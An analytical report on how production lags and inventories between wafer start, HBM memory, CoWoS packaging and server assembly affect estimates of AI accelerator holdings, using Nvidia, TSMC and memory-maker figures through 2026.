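# Production Lags and Inventories Between Wafer Start and Delivered AI Accelerator

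## The path from wafer start to working server, and the stocks along it

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the arithmetic for training and running machine-learning models. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, designs its accelerators and has other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks. Cloud companies and AI laboratories then install the racks in data centers.

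The whole sequence can take more than half a year, and parts can pile up at every step. This complicates estimates of how much AI computing power a country has. Public counts of accelerators are scarce, so analysts often start from inputs, such as how many wafers TSMC processed, how many packages it could assemble, and how much memory the memory makers sold. But inputs used in one quarter become accelerators in a later quarter, and some are stored for a long time first. Factory capacity in a given period is therefore an unreliable guide to the growth of national holdings, meaning the accelerators physically present in a country at a given date, whether or not they are running.

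The B300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is a convenient chip to follow. It made up 63% of Nvidia's accelerator sales by units in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip production from company accounts and industry reports. Each B300 has two processor dies (a die is one chip cut from a finished wafer) and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which comes in stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, which draws on a teardown of a B300 server, describes a 36-gigabyte stack with twelve memory dies on top of a base die. Eight of these stacks make up the 288 gigabytes, so one accelerator needs two processor dies, eight base dies and 96 good memory dies, and a shortage of any of them leaves the others in storage.

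### Fabrication, wafer test and dicing

Production begins at wafer start, when a blank silicon wafer enters the production line of a fabrication plant, or fab. The fab builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, machines deposit material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive film, expose the film through a patterned mask, etch away part of the surface, then clean and inspect the wafer. Because the steps are much the same for every mask, engineers express fab time in days per mask layer.

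Estimates of that rate vary widely. An engineer at the chipmaker Microchip, writing for EmbeddedRelated, collected several. Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley put the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer in 2017, with the best fabs at 0.8. A Qualcomm engineer gave 1.5 to 2 days in 2019, and a 2010 survey found 2.5. The Microchip engineer, who does not claim expertise in fab operations, settled on 1 to 2 days and thought the upper end more likely.

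Sources disagree less about the number of masks. The B300's processors come from TSMC's 5-nanometer family, for which WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* gives 81 masks and a blog post from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, gives 70 to 75. Seventy masks at one day each take ten weeks, and 81 masks at a day and a half each take a little over seventeen. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, put 5-nanometer fab time at about three months, which is near the middle of that range and works out to 1.1 to 1.3 days per mask.

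Ten to seventeen weeks also fits the industry's own figures reasonably well. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written by Falan Yinug for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2021, explains why chip output could not rise quickly. The association's figures, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated, are about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The association had an interest in stressing how slow the work is, but its upper figure is not implausible, because 20 weeks over 81 masks is about 1.7 days per layer, which is within the Microchip engineer's range. Ten to seventeen weeks is therefore a working range for a B300 die, though a slow fab could exceed it.

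A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting for machines that are busy with other wafers. A fab could shorten the queues by starting fewer wafers, but it would then produce less, so fabs manage cycle time rather than minimize it. Lags therefore tend to lengthen in a boom, when analysts most want to infer output from capacity.

Newer processes take longer still. SemiAnalysis expected wafers made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 accelerators use, to spend well over three months in the fab. The newsletter quoted C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as saying that mass production would start in the second half of 2022 but that revenue would follow only in the first quarter of 2023 because of the cycle time. A company may announce either the start of production or the first sale.

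When the wafer leaves the line, technicians test each die with fine probes, record which ones fail, and saw the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing. Epoch AI estimates that testing and dicing together take one to four weeks, and that 50 to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer typically pass. The good dies can go straight to packaging or into a die bank, a stock of finished but unpackaged dies. Makers of ordinary chips keep die banks on purpose, because one die can become several products depending on its package. Pericom reported in 2013 that it could turn banked dies into finished products in three weeks or less. AI accelerators take considerably longer to package, and their die banks more often form because something else is missing.

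### Memory, packaging and final test

While TSMC makes the processors, the memory companies make HBM on separate lines. They fabricate the memory dies, drill vertical connections through the silicon, and bond the dies into stacks. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, estimated that HBM takes over two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5, the standard server memory (I-Connect007, *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*). It also estimated that HBM's yield is 20 to 30% below DDR5's.

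HBM production overlaps with processor wafer fabrication but takes longer, so the memory has to start first. How much earlier depends on what TrendForce meant by "final packaging". If it means packaging the HBM stack, HBM wafers have to start about eleven weeks before the processor wafers (26 weeks, against 13 for fabrication and two for test and dicing). If it means packaging the finished accelerator, the lead is about three weeks. Either way, Nvidia has to commit to memory before it knows how many good dies it will have. TrendForce found that buyers had already placed most of their orders for 2024 and, with narrow exceptions, could not cancel them. An early or oversized order therefore leaves an inventory of HBM stacks.

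The two branches meet at advanced packaging. TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC cannot begin until the memory arrives. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 10 weeks for CoWoS, and about 8 weeks for packaging, final assembly and final test together. Failures are expensive because they waste the good dies and memory in the package. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older CoWoS variant at 95 to 99%, and that of the variant Blackwell uses somewhat lower.

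Fabrication, test and dicing, and packaging follow one another, so their times add up. For a B300 the total runs from 17 weeks (10 + 1 + 6) to 31 (17 + 4 + 10), with a central case of about 23. Published totals for other chips are similar. A chart from the chipmaker NXP, which EmbeddedRelated reproduces, shows 21 weeks, 14 of them in the fab, and the Semiconductor Industry Association gives a maximum of 26. ECIA, the trade body for makers and distributors of electronic components, gives a range of 12 weeks to more than six months, which it attributes partly to transport between steps.

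These are cycle times, the time a product spends in manufacture. A customer's lead time, from order to delivery, can be much shorter if the supplier has stock, or much longer if the order has to wait for a production slot. In July 2026 packaging slots were short. Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and that he welcomed rival packaging technologies because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

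### Boards, racks and the data center

A finished, tested accelerator cannot run on its own. Server makers solder or plug it into boards, add processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and test the complete rack. The buyer then needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run the rack. These steps all come after packaging and add to the total lag.

Server assembly time is harder to estimate than fab time because it has no standard measure like days per mask layer. The best-documented dates come from product launches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that the chips for Vera Rubin, the platform that succeeds Blackwell, were in TSMC's fabs, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. In January 2026 he said that all six chips were back from manufacturing partners and that customers would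 deploy them in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). Nvidia (2026) announced on May 31 that Taiwan's leading server makers were building Rubin systems at scale, with a supply chain of more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

Nearly five months passed between having the chips and producing systems in volume, with customer use later still. Five months is better read as a rough upper limit than as a normal assembly time, because a new design needs debugging that an established one like the B300 does not. The announcements are also ambiguous, since "in production" can mean a first batch of chips or a line that turns out racks every day. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* noted that Nvidia had already declared Rubin in production in January and again in March.

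Racks can also arrive before the data center is ready. When an analyst asked Wei about this on the July call, he said TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips "will not be put in inventory". This is some evidence that TSMC takes the risk seriously, but the assurance came from a company that was raising its investment budget that day, and Wei gave no figure for chips already in storage.

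### Who owns the parts

Accountants sort a manufacturer's inventory into raw materials, work in process (parts in production but not yet finished) and finished goods (completed but unsold products). An object can change category when it changes hands. A processed wafer counts as finished goods for TSMC, but the dies on it count as work in process for Nvidia. The stages, stocks and usual owners for a B300 are roughly as follows.

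| Stage | Time | Stock that can form afterwards | Usual owner of that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 10–17 weeks | Finished wafers awaiting test | TSMC until it transfers the wafers, then Nvidia |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Die bank | Nvidia, as work in process |
| HBM production (overlaps with the two stages above) | Over two quarters | HBM stacks | Memory maker, then Nvidia as raw materials |
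| Advanced packaging and final test | 6–10 weeks | Finished accelerators | Nvidia, as finished goods |
| Board and rack assembly | Up to about five months for a new platform | Boards and racks | Server maker |
| Shipment and installation | Depends on the site | Racks without power or space | Cloud company or other buyer |

The middle rows rest partly on inference, because companies do not publish what each inventory category contains. In a shorter note on the same data, Epoch AI assumes that the AI-related part of raw materials is mainly HBM, that dies become work in process once Nvidia receives them from TSMC, and that advance commitments to suppliers stay off the balance sheet. If the last assumption is right, Nvidia's inventory excludes wafers still in TSMC's fab, even those Nvidia has promised to buy. Google's and Amazon's chip stocks are harder to estimate from their accounts. Both companies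 design accelerators but rely on outside partners to manufacture and package them, so chips that have not yet shipped do not appear on their balance sheets.

A die owned by an American company may be in a packaging plant in Taiwan, and it adds nothing to American holdings until it is packaged and shipped. The value of a stock also doesn't show how many chips it contains, and a modest sum under work in process can represent many future accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that logic wafers (the wafers that carry the processors) accounted for about 13% of what the four largest designers spent on accelerator components in 2025, and HBM for about 60%. A die bank therefore costs little compared with the same number of finished accelerators. The chief financial officer of Analog Devices, which makes much simpler chips, put the ratio for his own products at ten cents on the dollar.

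### Stocks and flows

The link between inputs and output is a material balance: opening stock plus additions minus removals equals closing stock. Rearranged for a production line, it reads:

output = inputs started − losses − rise in stocks

Every term has to be in the same unit, such as the number of accelerators that the parts could make. Suppose that in one quarter TSMC starts enough wafers for 300,000 accelerators, defects destroy the equivalent of 30,000, and work in process rises by 60,000. The line then completes 210,000. If Nvidia's finished goods rise by 20,000, it sells 190,000. If stocks at server makers, in transit and in warehouses rise by 30,000, data centers gain 160,000. An analyst who counted wafer starts correctly would still overstate the gain by almost 90%. When stocks fall, a country can gain more accelerators than the quarter's inputs could have made.

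By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items in process in a steady system equals throughput multiplied by the average time each item spends in the system. A line that completes 100,000 accelerators a month and takes six months over each one therefore holds 600,000 in process. The same calculation applies to each stage. If wafers spend three months in the fab, the fab holds 300,000 accelerators' worth, and if packaging and final test take two months, that stage holds 200,000. At eight HBM stacks per accelerator and six months to make each stack, the memory makers would have 4.8 million stacks in process for this one product. A large stock may therefore indicate hoarding or weak demand only if it exceeds what the cycle time requires.

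Companies report a version of the same ratio in money, as inventory days, the value of inventory divided by the daily cost of sales. TSMC's rose by seven days to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to the ramp-up of N2, its 2-nanometer process. Wei had said in TrendForce's *TSMC Confirms N2P for 2H26* (2025) that N2 would enter mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, N2 accounted for only 3% of wafer revenue. Wafers were entering the line faster than finished ones were leaving it, as happens in any ramp.

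### What growth does to a same-period comparison

AI chip production is normally ramping up, so input in a given period exceeds output. Suppose input grows at a constant rate g, so that input at time t is I(t) = I(0)·e^(gt), and every part is completed after the same lag of L months from the use of its input. Ignoring losses, output at time t is I(t − L), which equals I(t)·e^(−gL). Treating a period's input as its output therefore overstates output by a factor of e^(gL), whether the period is a month, a quarter or a year.

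Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, or about 4.5% a month compounded (g = 0.044 in the formula). A two-month lag, roughly the time from the start of packaging to a finished accelerator, gives an overstatement of 9%. A six-month lag gives 30%, since the factor is the square root of a year's growth (√(66/39) ≈ 1.30). The 30% figure would apply to a comparison between packaging and running servers if delivery and installation took another four months. It would also apply to a comparison between wafer starts and finished accelerators if wafer starts grew at the same pace as CoWoS capacity, which they may not.

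TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the growth rate is uncertain. According to industry reports used by Epoch AI, capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Across those ranges, the overstatement for 2025 is 8% to 14% for a two-month lag and 27% to 46% for a six-month lag. In 2024, when capacity more than doubled, it was about 17% and 61%, using the midpoints of the capacity estimates. If capacity reaches the 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month forecast for the end of 2026, the 2026 overstatement will fall to about 6% and 20%. A correction factor calculated for one year should therefore not be applied to the next.

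The formula is a special case of the material balance. If input is 100,000 accelerators' worth a month and growing at the 2025 rate, a six-month lag makes output about 77,000 a month, and the other 23,000 add to work in process. The stock of work in process is then about 528,000. Little's law gives 461,000 with current output and 600,000 with current input, so it is only approximate in a growing system.

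All of this assumes a fixed lag, but a bottleneck can make the lag grow. Suppose the fab delivers dies for 120,000 accelerators a month, packaging can handle only 100,000, and neither rate is growing. With g at zero, the formula predicts no overstatement. Yet wafer output exceeds accelerator output by 20% every month, and the die bank grows by enough dies for 20,000 accelerators. After six months it holds dies for 120,000 accelerators, and a die that joins the back of the queue waits 36 days before packaging starts. Cumulative wafer output, less losses, still sets a ceiling on how many accelerators can have been completed, but the timing depends on when packaging catches up.

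## Nvidia's H100 dies that waited for packaging in 2023

In the first half of 2023, TSMC could make processor dies for Nvidia's H100 faster than it could package them. The H100, part of the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, was the accelerator AI companies wanted most. It has a single 814-square-millimeter processor die, made on a variant of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, and the standard server version adds five 16-gigabyte HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia ordered H100 wafers long before there was capacity to package the dies, and that TSMC stored the wafers.

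### Idle fabs and full packaging lines

While demand for AI chips climbed, the rest of TSMC's business shrank because makers of phones and personal computers had too many chips in stock and cut their orders. Shipments fell from nearly 4 million wafers a quarter to 3.7 million in the last quarter of 2022 and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis's *TSMC's Heroic Assumption*. Industry sources cited in DIGITIMES's *TSMC may see 5nm capacity utilization drop below 70% in 2Q23* expected the 5- and 4-nanometer lines to run at about 75% of capacity in the first quarter of 2023 and perhaps below 70% in the second. On July 20, in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, executives said that quarterly revenue had fallen 6.2% in dollar terms and named idle capacity as a main cause of the lower gross margin. AI processors for servers brought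 in only about 6% of revenue, too little to make up for the decline in phones and PCs.

The weak phone market freed little CoWoS packaging capacity or HBM, because AI chips already took most of both. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report of July 5, judged that AI demand had absorbed all the spare capacity by the first quarter, and expected the H100 to stay sold out until early 2024. TSMC could reportedly process about 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and Nvidia had booked 40% of the coming year's capacity, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023).

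Nvidia ordered a large number of wafers anyway. Patel and colleagues wrote that the order covered both the H100 and NVSwitch, the chip that links accelerators inside a server (a standard board carries eight H100s and four switches). TSMC started the wafers immediately, to hold them until the later stages of production had room. This was a die bank in a loose sense, because TSMC kept whole wafers with a few processing steps left. According to SemiAnalysis, the wafers counted as TSMC's work in process, and TSMC would book the revenue and transfer ownership only after finishing them. With a B300, by contrast, Nvidia usually owns the banked dies.

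Both companies gained from this. Extra wafers kept TSMC's machines busy, which supported its margins, and Nvidia's commitment to buy them limited its risk. Nvidia kept the stock off its balance sheet and received what Patel and colleagues called "a bit of a pricing benefit". The benefit was probably small. SemiAnalysis had reported earlier that TSMC was not cutting prices in 2023, and said several large chip designers had confirmed this for 5-nanometer-class wafers. That report is compatible with a private concession in return for Nvidia's commitment, but not with a general discount.

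Time may have mattered more to Nvidia than price, although this is an inference. If Nvidia has a nearly finished wafer when a packaging slot opens, it avoids waiting through almost all of the 10 to 17 weeks of fabrication.

Over the summer, TSMC pushed back its forecast of when packaging would catch up with demand. On the July call, Wei said that TSMC could supply enough wafers but not enough CoWoS, and that the shortage would ease "probably towards the end of next year". TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024. On the same call Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned against extrapolating from the "short-term frenzy" over AI, which may help explain why TSMC had not expanded packaging sooner. On September 6, Liu said that TSMC was meeting about 80% of customers' needs and expected relief in a year and a half, or around March 2025. He said TSMC was short of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips,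 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC: Shortage of Nvidia's AI GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that he attributed the shortage to a sudden tripling of demand for CoWoS.

### How firm the evidence is

TSMC executives described both the idle fabs and the packaging shortage, and Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, also said the bottleneck was packaging rather than wafer supply, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023).

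The only source for the die bank itself is SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this supply chain and talks to companies in it, so it could well have known. But Patel and colleagues named no source for the claim and did not say how large the stock was, and neither TSMC nor Nvidia confirmed it in their July and August results.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with H100 dies waiting for packaging in 2023, but they don't prove it. Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary* gives inventory of $4.61 billion and obligations to suppliers of $7.27 billion at the end of April 2023. Nvidia's *Q2FY24 CFO Commentary* shows that by the end of July, inventory had fallen to $4.32 billion while obligations had risen by about half, to $11.15 billion. Wafers that Nvidia had promised to buy but TSMC still owned would produce this pattern, as would advance orders for memory and packaging. Nvidia said only that the increase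 in obligations was for long-term supply for its data-center business. Inventory days fell from 165 to 97, mostly because the daily cost of sales grew by about 60%.

TSMC's accounts don't show how many dies were waiting either, because a large die bank could easily go unnoticed in its inventory figures. Its inventory days rose by three to 99 in the second quarter, which it attributed mainly to the ramp of its 3-nanometer process. TSMC's cost of sales was about $7.2 billion for the quarter, or $79 million a day. If a nearly finished 5-nanometer wafer cost TSMC $8,000 (an assumption, since TSMC doesn't publish the figure), one day of inventory would equal about 10,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 H100 dies, of which 30 to 50 would work at the yields Epoch AI gives for advanced chips. One day of inventory could therefore include dies for 300,000 to 500,000 accelerators, or about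 one quarter's shipments at the rate of 400,000 a quarter that Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to reach.

TSMC's later results are weak evidence of how many wafers were going into the die bank, because TSMC earns no revenue from wafers in the bank until they leave it. The 5-nanometer process rose from 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter to 37% in the third, and TSMC (2023) cited higher demand for it. The die bank probably existed, but its size is unknown.

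### What the bottleneck did to the count

A production line can finish parts no faster than its slowest stage allows. If earlier stages run faster, and someone is willing to pay for the extra parts, the surplus waits in front of the slowest stage. Later stages can handle everything that reaches them, so parts pass through them in the normal cycle time.

Either CoWoS packaging or HBM supply could have been the tightest constraint on H100 production in 2023. Patel and colleagues called CoWoS the real bottleneck, but they also described HBM as limited, with SK Hynix the only company shipping the H100's type of memory in volume. Processor dies would have waited in either case, while HBM stacks would have piled up only if packaging was the tighter constraint.

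To illustrate the effect on output with invented numbers, suppose a fab finishes dies for 100 accelerators a month and the packaging line can handle 60. After six months, packaging capacity doubles to 120 while the fab stays at 100. This example leaves out defects and the time spent in packaging.

| Months | Dies finished | Accelerators packaged | Dies in the bank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
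| 7–12 | 600 | 720 | 120 |
| 13–18 | 600 | 720 | 0 |
| 19–24 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

An analyst who estimates accelerator output by counting dies will get 600 for the first six months, when actual output is 360, and 1,200 for the next twelve months, when it is 1,440. The first estimate is two thirds too high and the second is a sixth too low. Monthly output doubles between month 6 and month 7 with no change in the fab. Over the full 18 months, both counts total 1,800.

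Packaging capacity is the better guide to output while the die bank lasts. In month 19 the bank is empty, output falls back to 100, and a count based on packaging capacity becomes 20% too high. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly when the bank runs out, which is hard to estimate when nobody has published its size.

The example also shows why Nvidia might pay for dies it could not yet use. Suppose it had ordered only enough wafers for 60 dies a month and raised the order to 120 when the new packaging lines opened. Because fabrication takes three months, output would have stayed at 60 until month 10, and Nvidia would have lost 180 accelerators. A bank of 180 dies would have prevented the loss. Nvidia could also have ordered the extra wafers three months ahead, but only if it trusted TSMC's date for the new lines.

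Packaging actually expanded much more than in the example. In July 2023, 3D InCites relayed reports that TSMC planned to reach 11,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year and 14,500 to 16,600 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC reached 35,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2024, more than twice the plan. Stockpiled dies can supply such an expansion immediately, so a forecast of 2024 output based on the 2023 packaging plan would have been far too low, and one based on 2023 wafer starts could also have been too low.

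How long the H100 die bank lasted is also unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months* reports UBS's finding that the wait for an H100 had shortened from 8–11 months to 3–4, and links the change to growing CoWoS capacity. Three to four months is about the minimum time from wafer start to a finished accelerator, so Nvidia was probably filling many orders from wafers it had started before the customer ordered. It could have done so by drawing on a die bank or by producing to a forecast.

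Accelerators take time to enter service after their dies leave the bank. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) traces a hypothetical order placed in March. Nvidia books the sale in July, the server maker books its own in October, and the cloud company CoreWeave rents out the machines in November. The example is deliberately slow, but it implies that a jump in packaging can take months to show up in national holdings.

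### The scarcest step in 2026

By March 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that the main limit on AI chips had shifted from packaging back to wafer production. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) ranked TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as the tightest constraint, followed by memory, and described CoWoS as "tight but easing". Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 were all moving to the 3-nanometer process. SemiAnalysis projected that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not add enough capacity for two years because it lacked clean-room space, the filtered halls in which fabs operate.

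In 2023, weak phone sales left 5-nanometer machines idle, but Chiam and colleagues expected AI companies to take any 3-nanometer wafers that phone makers gave up in 2026. They estimated that moving a quarter of the phone makers' wafers that year to accelerators would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if buyers could also get the memory and packaging. Memory would be hard to get because HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Rising prices had also made ordinary memory about as profitable, so memory makers had less reason to switch to HBM.

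If that account is right, 3-nanometer dies should not be piling up. Their owners have every reason to package each good die immediately, so the stock should be close to what the cycle time requires. Wafer starts, adjusted for losses and the production lag, would then predict output fairly well, while an estimate based on packaging capacity would be too high. HBM stacks could accumulate if buyers had contracted for more memory than their dies could use. An increase in wafer supply might quickly reverse this, making memory the scarcest part and leaving dies waiting for it.

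Blackwell dies could still pile up waiting for memory or packaging, because Nvidia makes them on a 5-nanometer-class process that the 3-nanometer shortage does not limit. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026.

In July 2026, Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. That is harder to fit with this account, because it suggests that some customers could get wafers they could not package. Chiam and colleagues had argued that TSMC sized its CoWoS capacity to match its supply of 3-nanometer wafers. If so, a small delay in either wafer supply or packaging could move the queue to that step, and different customers could face different shortages. Wei's statement is later and first-hand, so an estimate for late 2026 should allow for some dies waiting for packaging.

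The rule also covers only stocks that a bottleneck creates, which excludes the die bank that Huawei built up because it expected to lose access to TSMC. Nvidia's balance sheet offers a partial test. Work in process that grows much faster than sales would suggest that dies are waiting, and a similar rise in raw materials would suggest that memory is. The test fails if TSMC holds the wafers on its own books, as it reportedly did in 2023.

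## What the accounts of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers disclose, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia's inventory tripled in eighteen months, from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026. Listed companies have to publish this figure every quarter, so it is the most regular public evidence of stocks along the production line. It is hard to interpret because the value of inventory can rise when more accelerators are on the way, when fewer customers are buying them, or when memory prices go up. TSMC and the memory makers publish inventories too, but theirs mix AI parts with parts for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

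### From purchase to sale in Nvidia's books

Nvidia carries raw materials, work in process and finished goods at cost. If Epoch AI's reading of these lines is right, HBM stacks start as raw materials and dies as work in process. When packaging starts, Nvidia moves the memory into work in process and adds the packaging fee. The tested accelerator is a finished good until Nvidia sells it, when its accumulated cost moves from inventory to cost of revenue.

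Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia pays $700 for the dies in one accelerator, $3,000 for the memory, and $1,300 for packaging, testing and everything else. Nvidia records the finished accelerator in inventory at its cost of $5,000, whatever its selling price. If it sells for $20,000, the gross margin is 75%, which was Nvidia's company-wide margin in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, each dollar of inventory corresponds to four dollars of sales, so the July inventory corresponds to about $126 billion of revenue. Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter was $115.8 billion.

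Under both American and international accounting rules, a die passes from TSMC's books to Nvidia's when Nvidia gains control of it, even if the die has not been shipped. The exact moment depends on contracts that the two companies do not publish. A die bank that TSMC keeps as unfinished wafers, as it reportedly did in 2023, does not appear in Nvidia's inventory.

Companies record inventory at no more than its cost and must write it down when they no longer expect to recover that cost. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 for excess inventory and purchase obligations tied to the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market that new export controls had made hard to sell. A write-down lowers the recorded value of inventory without changing the number of chips held.

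### Inventory and days held

Days held means the same as inventory days and is calculated here for a 91-day quarter. It is how long the stock would last at the current rate of sales, which is also roughly how long the average dollar stays in inventory. The table also includes a version that divides by the next quarter's cost of revenue, because Nvidia will sell most of its current inventory in that quarter.

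| End of quarter | Inventory ($ billion) | Cost of revenue in the quarter ($ billion) | Days held | Days held at the next quarter's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 86 | 71 |
| April 2025 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 80 | 80 |
| July 2025 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 106 | 90 |
| October 2025 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 119 | 106 |
| January 2026 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 114 | 95 |
| April 2026 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 115 | 98 |
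| July 2026 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 119 | 98 |

The inventory totals for January and July 2026 are from the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Those for January and October 2025 are from Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025), and the two April figures are from OpenCapital, a financial-data site. The July 2025 total is the January 2025 total plus the $4.9 billion increase in inventory shown in Nvidia's cash-flow statement for the first half of that fiscal year. Most of the costs are Nvidia's own figures, but those for October 2025 and January 2026 are calculated from the revenue and gross margin in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* and in the results that Nvidia (2026) announced in February.

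For the quarter ending in April 2025, the table shows 80 days of inventory, which leaves the H20 charge out of the cost of revenue. Including the charge would raise that cost to $17.4 billion and lower the figure to 59 days. The write-down also reduced the inventory itself, so 80 days is probably a little low.

Both versions show a build-up during 2025. Measured against the next quarter's sales, inventory rose from 71 days to 106 by October. It then settled at 95 to 98 days, so inventory in 2026 grew about as fast as the next quarter's sales. These levels are not extreme for Nvidia, which held 165 days of inventory in April 2023.

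In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8%, which implies a cost of revenue of about $29.2 billion. At that rate, 114 to 119 days of inventory would come to $37 billion to $38 billion. The next quarter will last 14 weeks instead of 13, so using 91 days in the calculation will understate days of inventory by about 7%.

The same figures give a material balance in dollars:

purchases ≈ cost of revenue + rise in inventory

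In the year to July 2026, Nvidia's cost of revenue was $76.7 billion and its inventory rose by $16.6 billion, so it took in about $93 billion of parts and manufacturing services. Using those purchases to estimate the year's sales at cost would give a figure about 22% too high. These estimates are approximate because cost of revenue also includes staff, warranties and write-downs. Nvidia will start to disclose its inventory purchases directly in its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, when a new US accounting standard requires it.

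The growth formula gives a similar answer. Cost of revenue grew 87% over the year, or about 5.2% a month compounded continuously. At that rate, a 22% overstatement corresponds to a lag of 3.8 months, or about 115 days, between purchase and sale. Both methods use the same inventory figures, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does suggest that a constant lag describes Nvidia's purchases and sales in this period reasonably well.

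### What 119 days includes and leaves out

Days held is an average in which expensive parts count for more. If component *i* makes up a share *s* of cost and spends *d* days in inventory, then in a steady state

days held = Σ sᵢ · dᵢ

Epoch AI's spending shares for 2025, 13% for logic wafers and 60% for HBM, are a rough guide to the weights. With these weights, storing every processor die for 90 days longer would raise Nvidia's days held by about 12, and storing all the HBM for 90 days longer would raise it by 54. The true weights are smaller, because Nvidia's cost of revenue also covers boards, networking equipment and other products, but memory would still count for more than four times as much as dies. The 20-day rise between January and July 2025 could therefore include a die bank holding three months of production.

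Nvidia's reported inventory excludes wafers still in TSMC's fab. A B300 wafer spends 10 to 17 weeks there, so by Little's law the fab always holds between 0.8 and 1.3 quarters' worth of dies for Nvidia's accelerators. The omission is modest in dollars, but it amounts to about a full quarter of accelerator output, and more if production is growing.

Adding a central estimate of 13 weeks in the fab to the 17 weeks that Nvidia holds its inventory gives 30 weeks from wafer start to sale, compared with about 23 weeks for manufacture alone. The 30-week total is rough because the 17 weeks mostly measure how long memory stays in inventory, and dies may move through faster or slower.

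Once Nvidia has both dies and memory, packaging and final test take 6 to 10 weeks, or 42 to 70 days. Nvidia's days of inventory are well above that range. Early memory deliveries, board assembly and unsold finished products would explain some of the difference. Some of the inventory is also not for AI. In the quarter to July 2026, the business that sells graphics cards and workstation chips brought in 7.5% of revenue. At an assumed gross margin of 50%, it would account for 15% of cost and perhaps a similar share of inventory.

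Nvidia's inventory also excludes accelerators it has sold, and many of its direct customers are not the final users. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 36% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and notes that a direct buyer may be a company that builds servers for others. Accelerators in such a company's factory are no longer in Nvidia's inventory but have not yet reached a data center. The location of the buyer's head office does not reliably indicate the country where the accelerators will end up.

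### The build before Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin went on sale in the quarter to October 2026. Until then, the Rubin parts Nvidia was paying for stayed in inventory because it had no Rubin sales. At the B300's pace, an accelerator sold in mid-September would have started as a wafer in early April and entered packaging in the second half of July. Rubin's 3-nanometer wafers take longer, and the memory had to start earlier still. Much of the Rubin supply for the first quarter of sales was therefore probably on Nvidia's balance sheet by the end of July. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the rise in inventory from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion to preparation for this launch.

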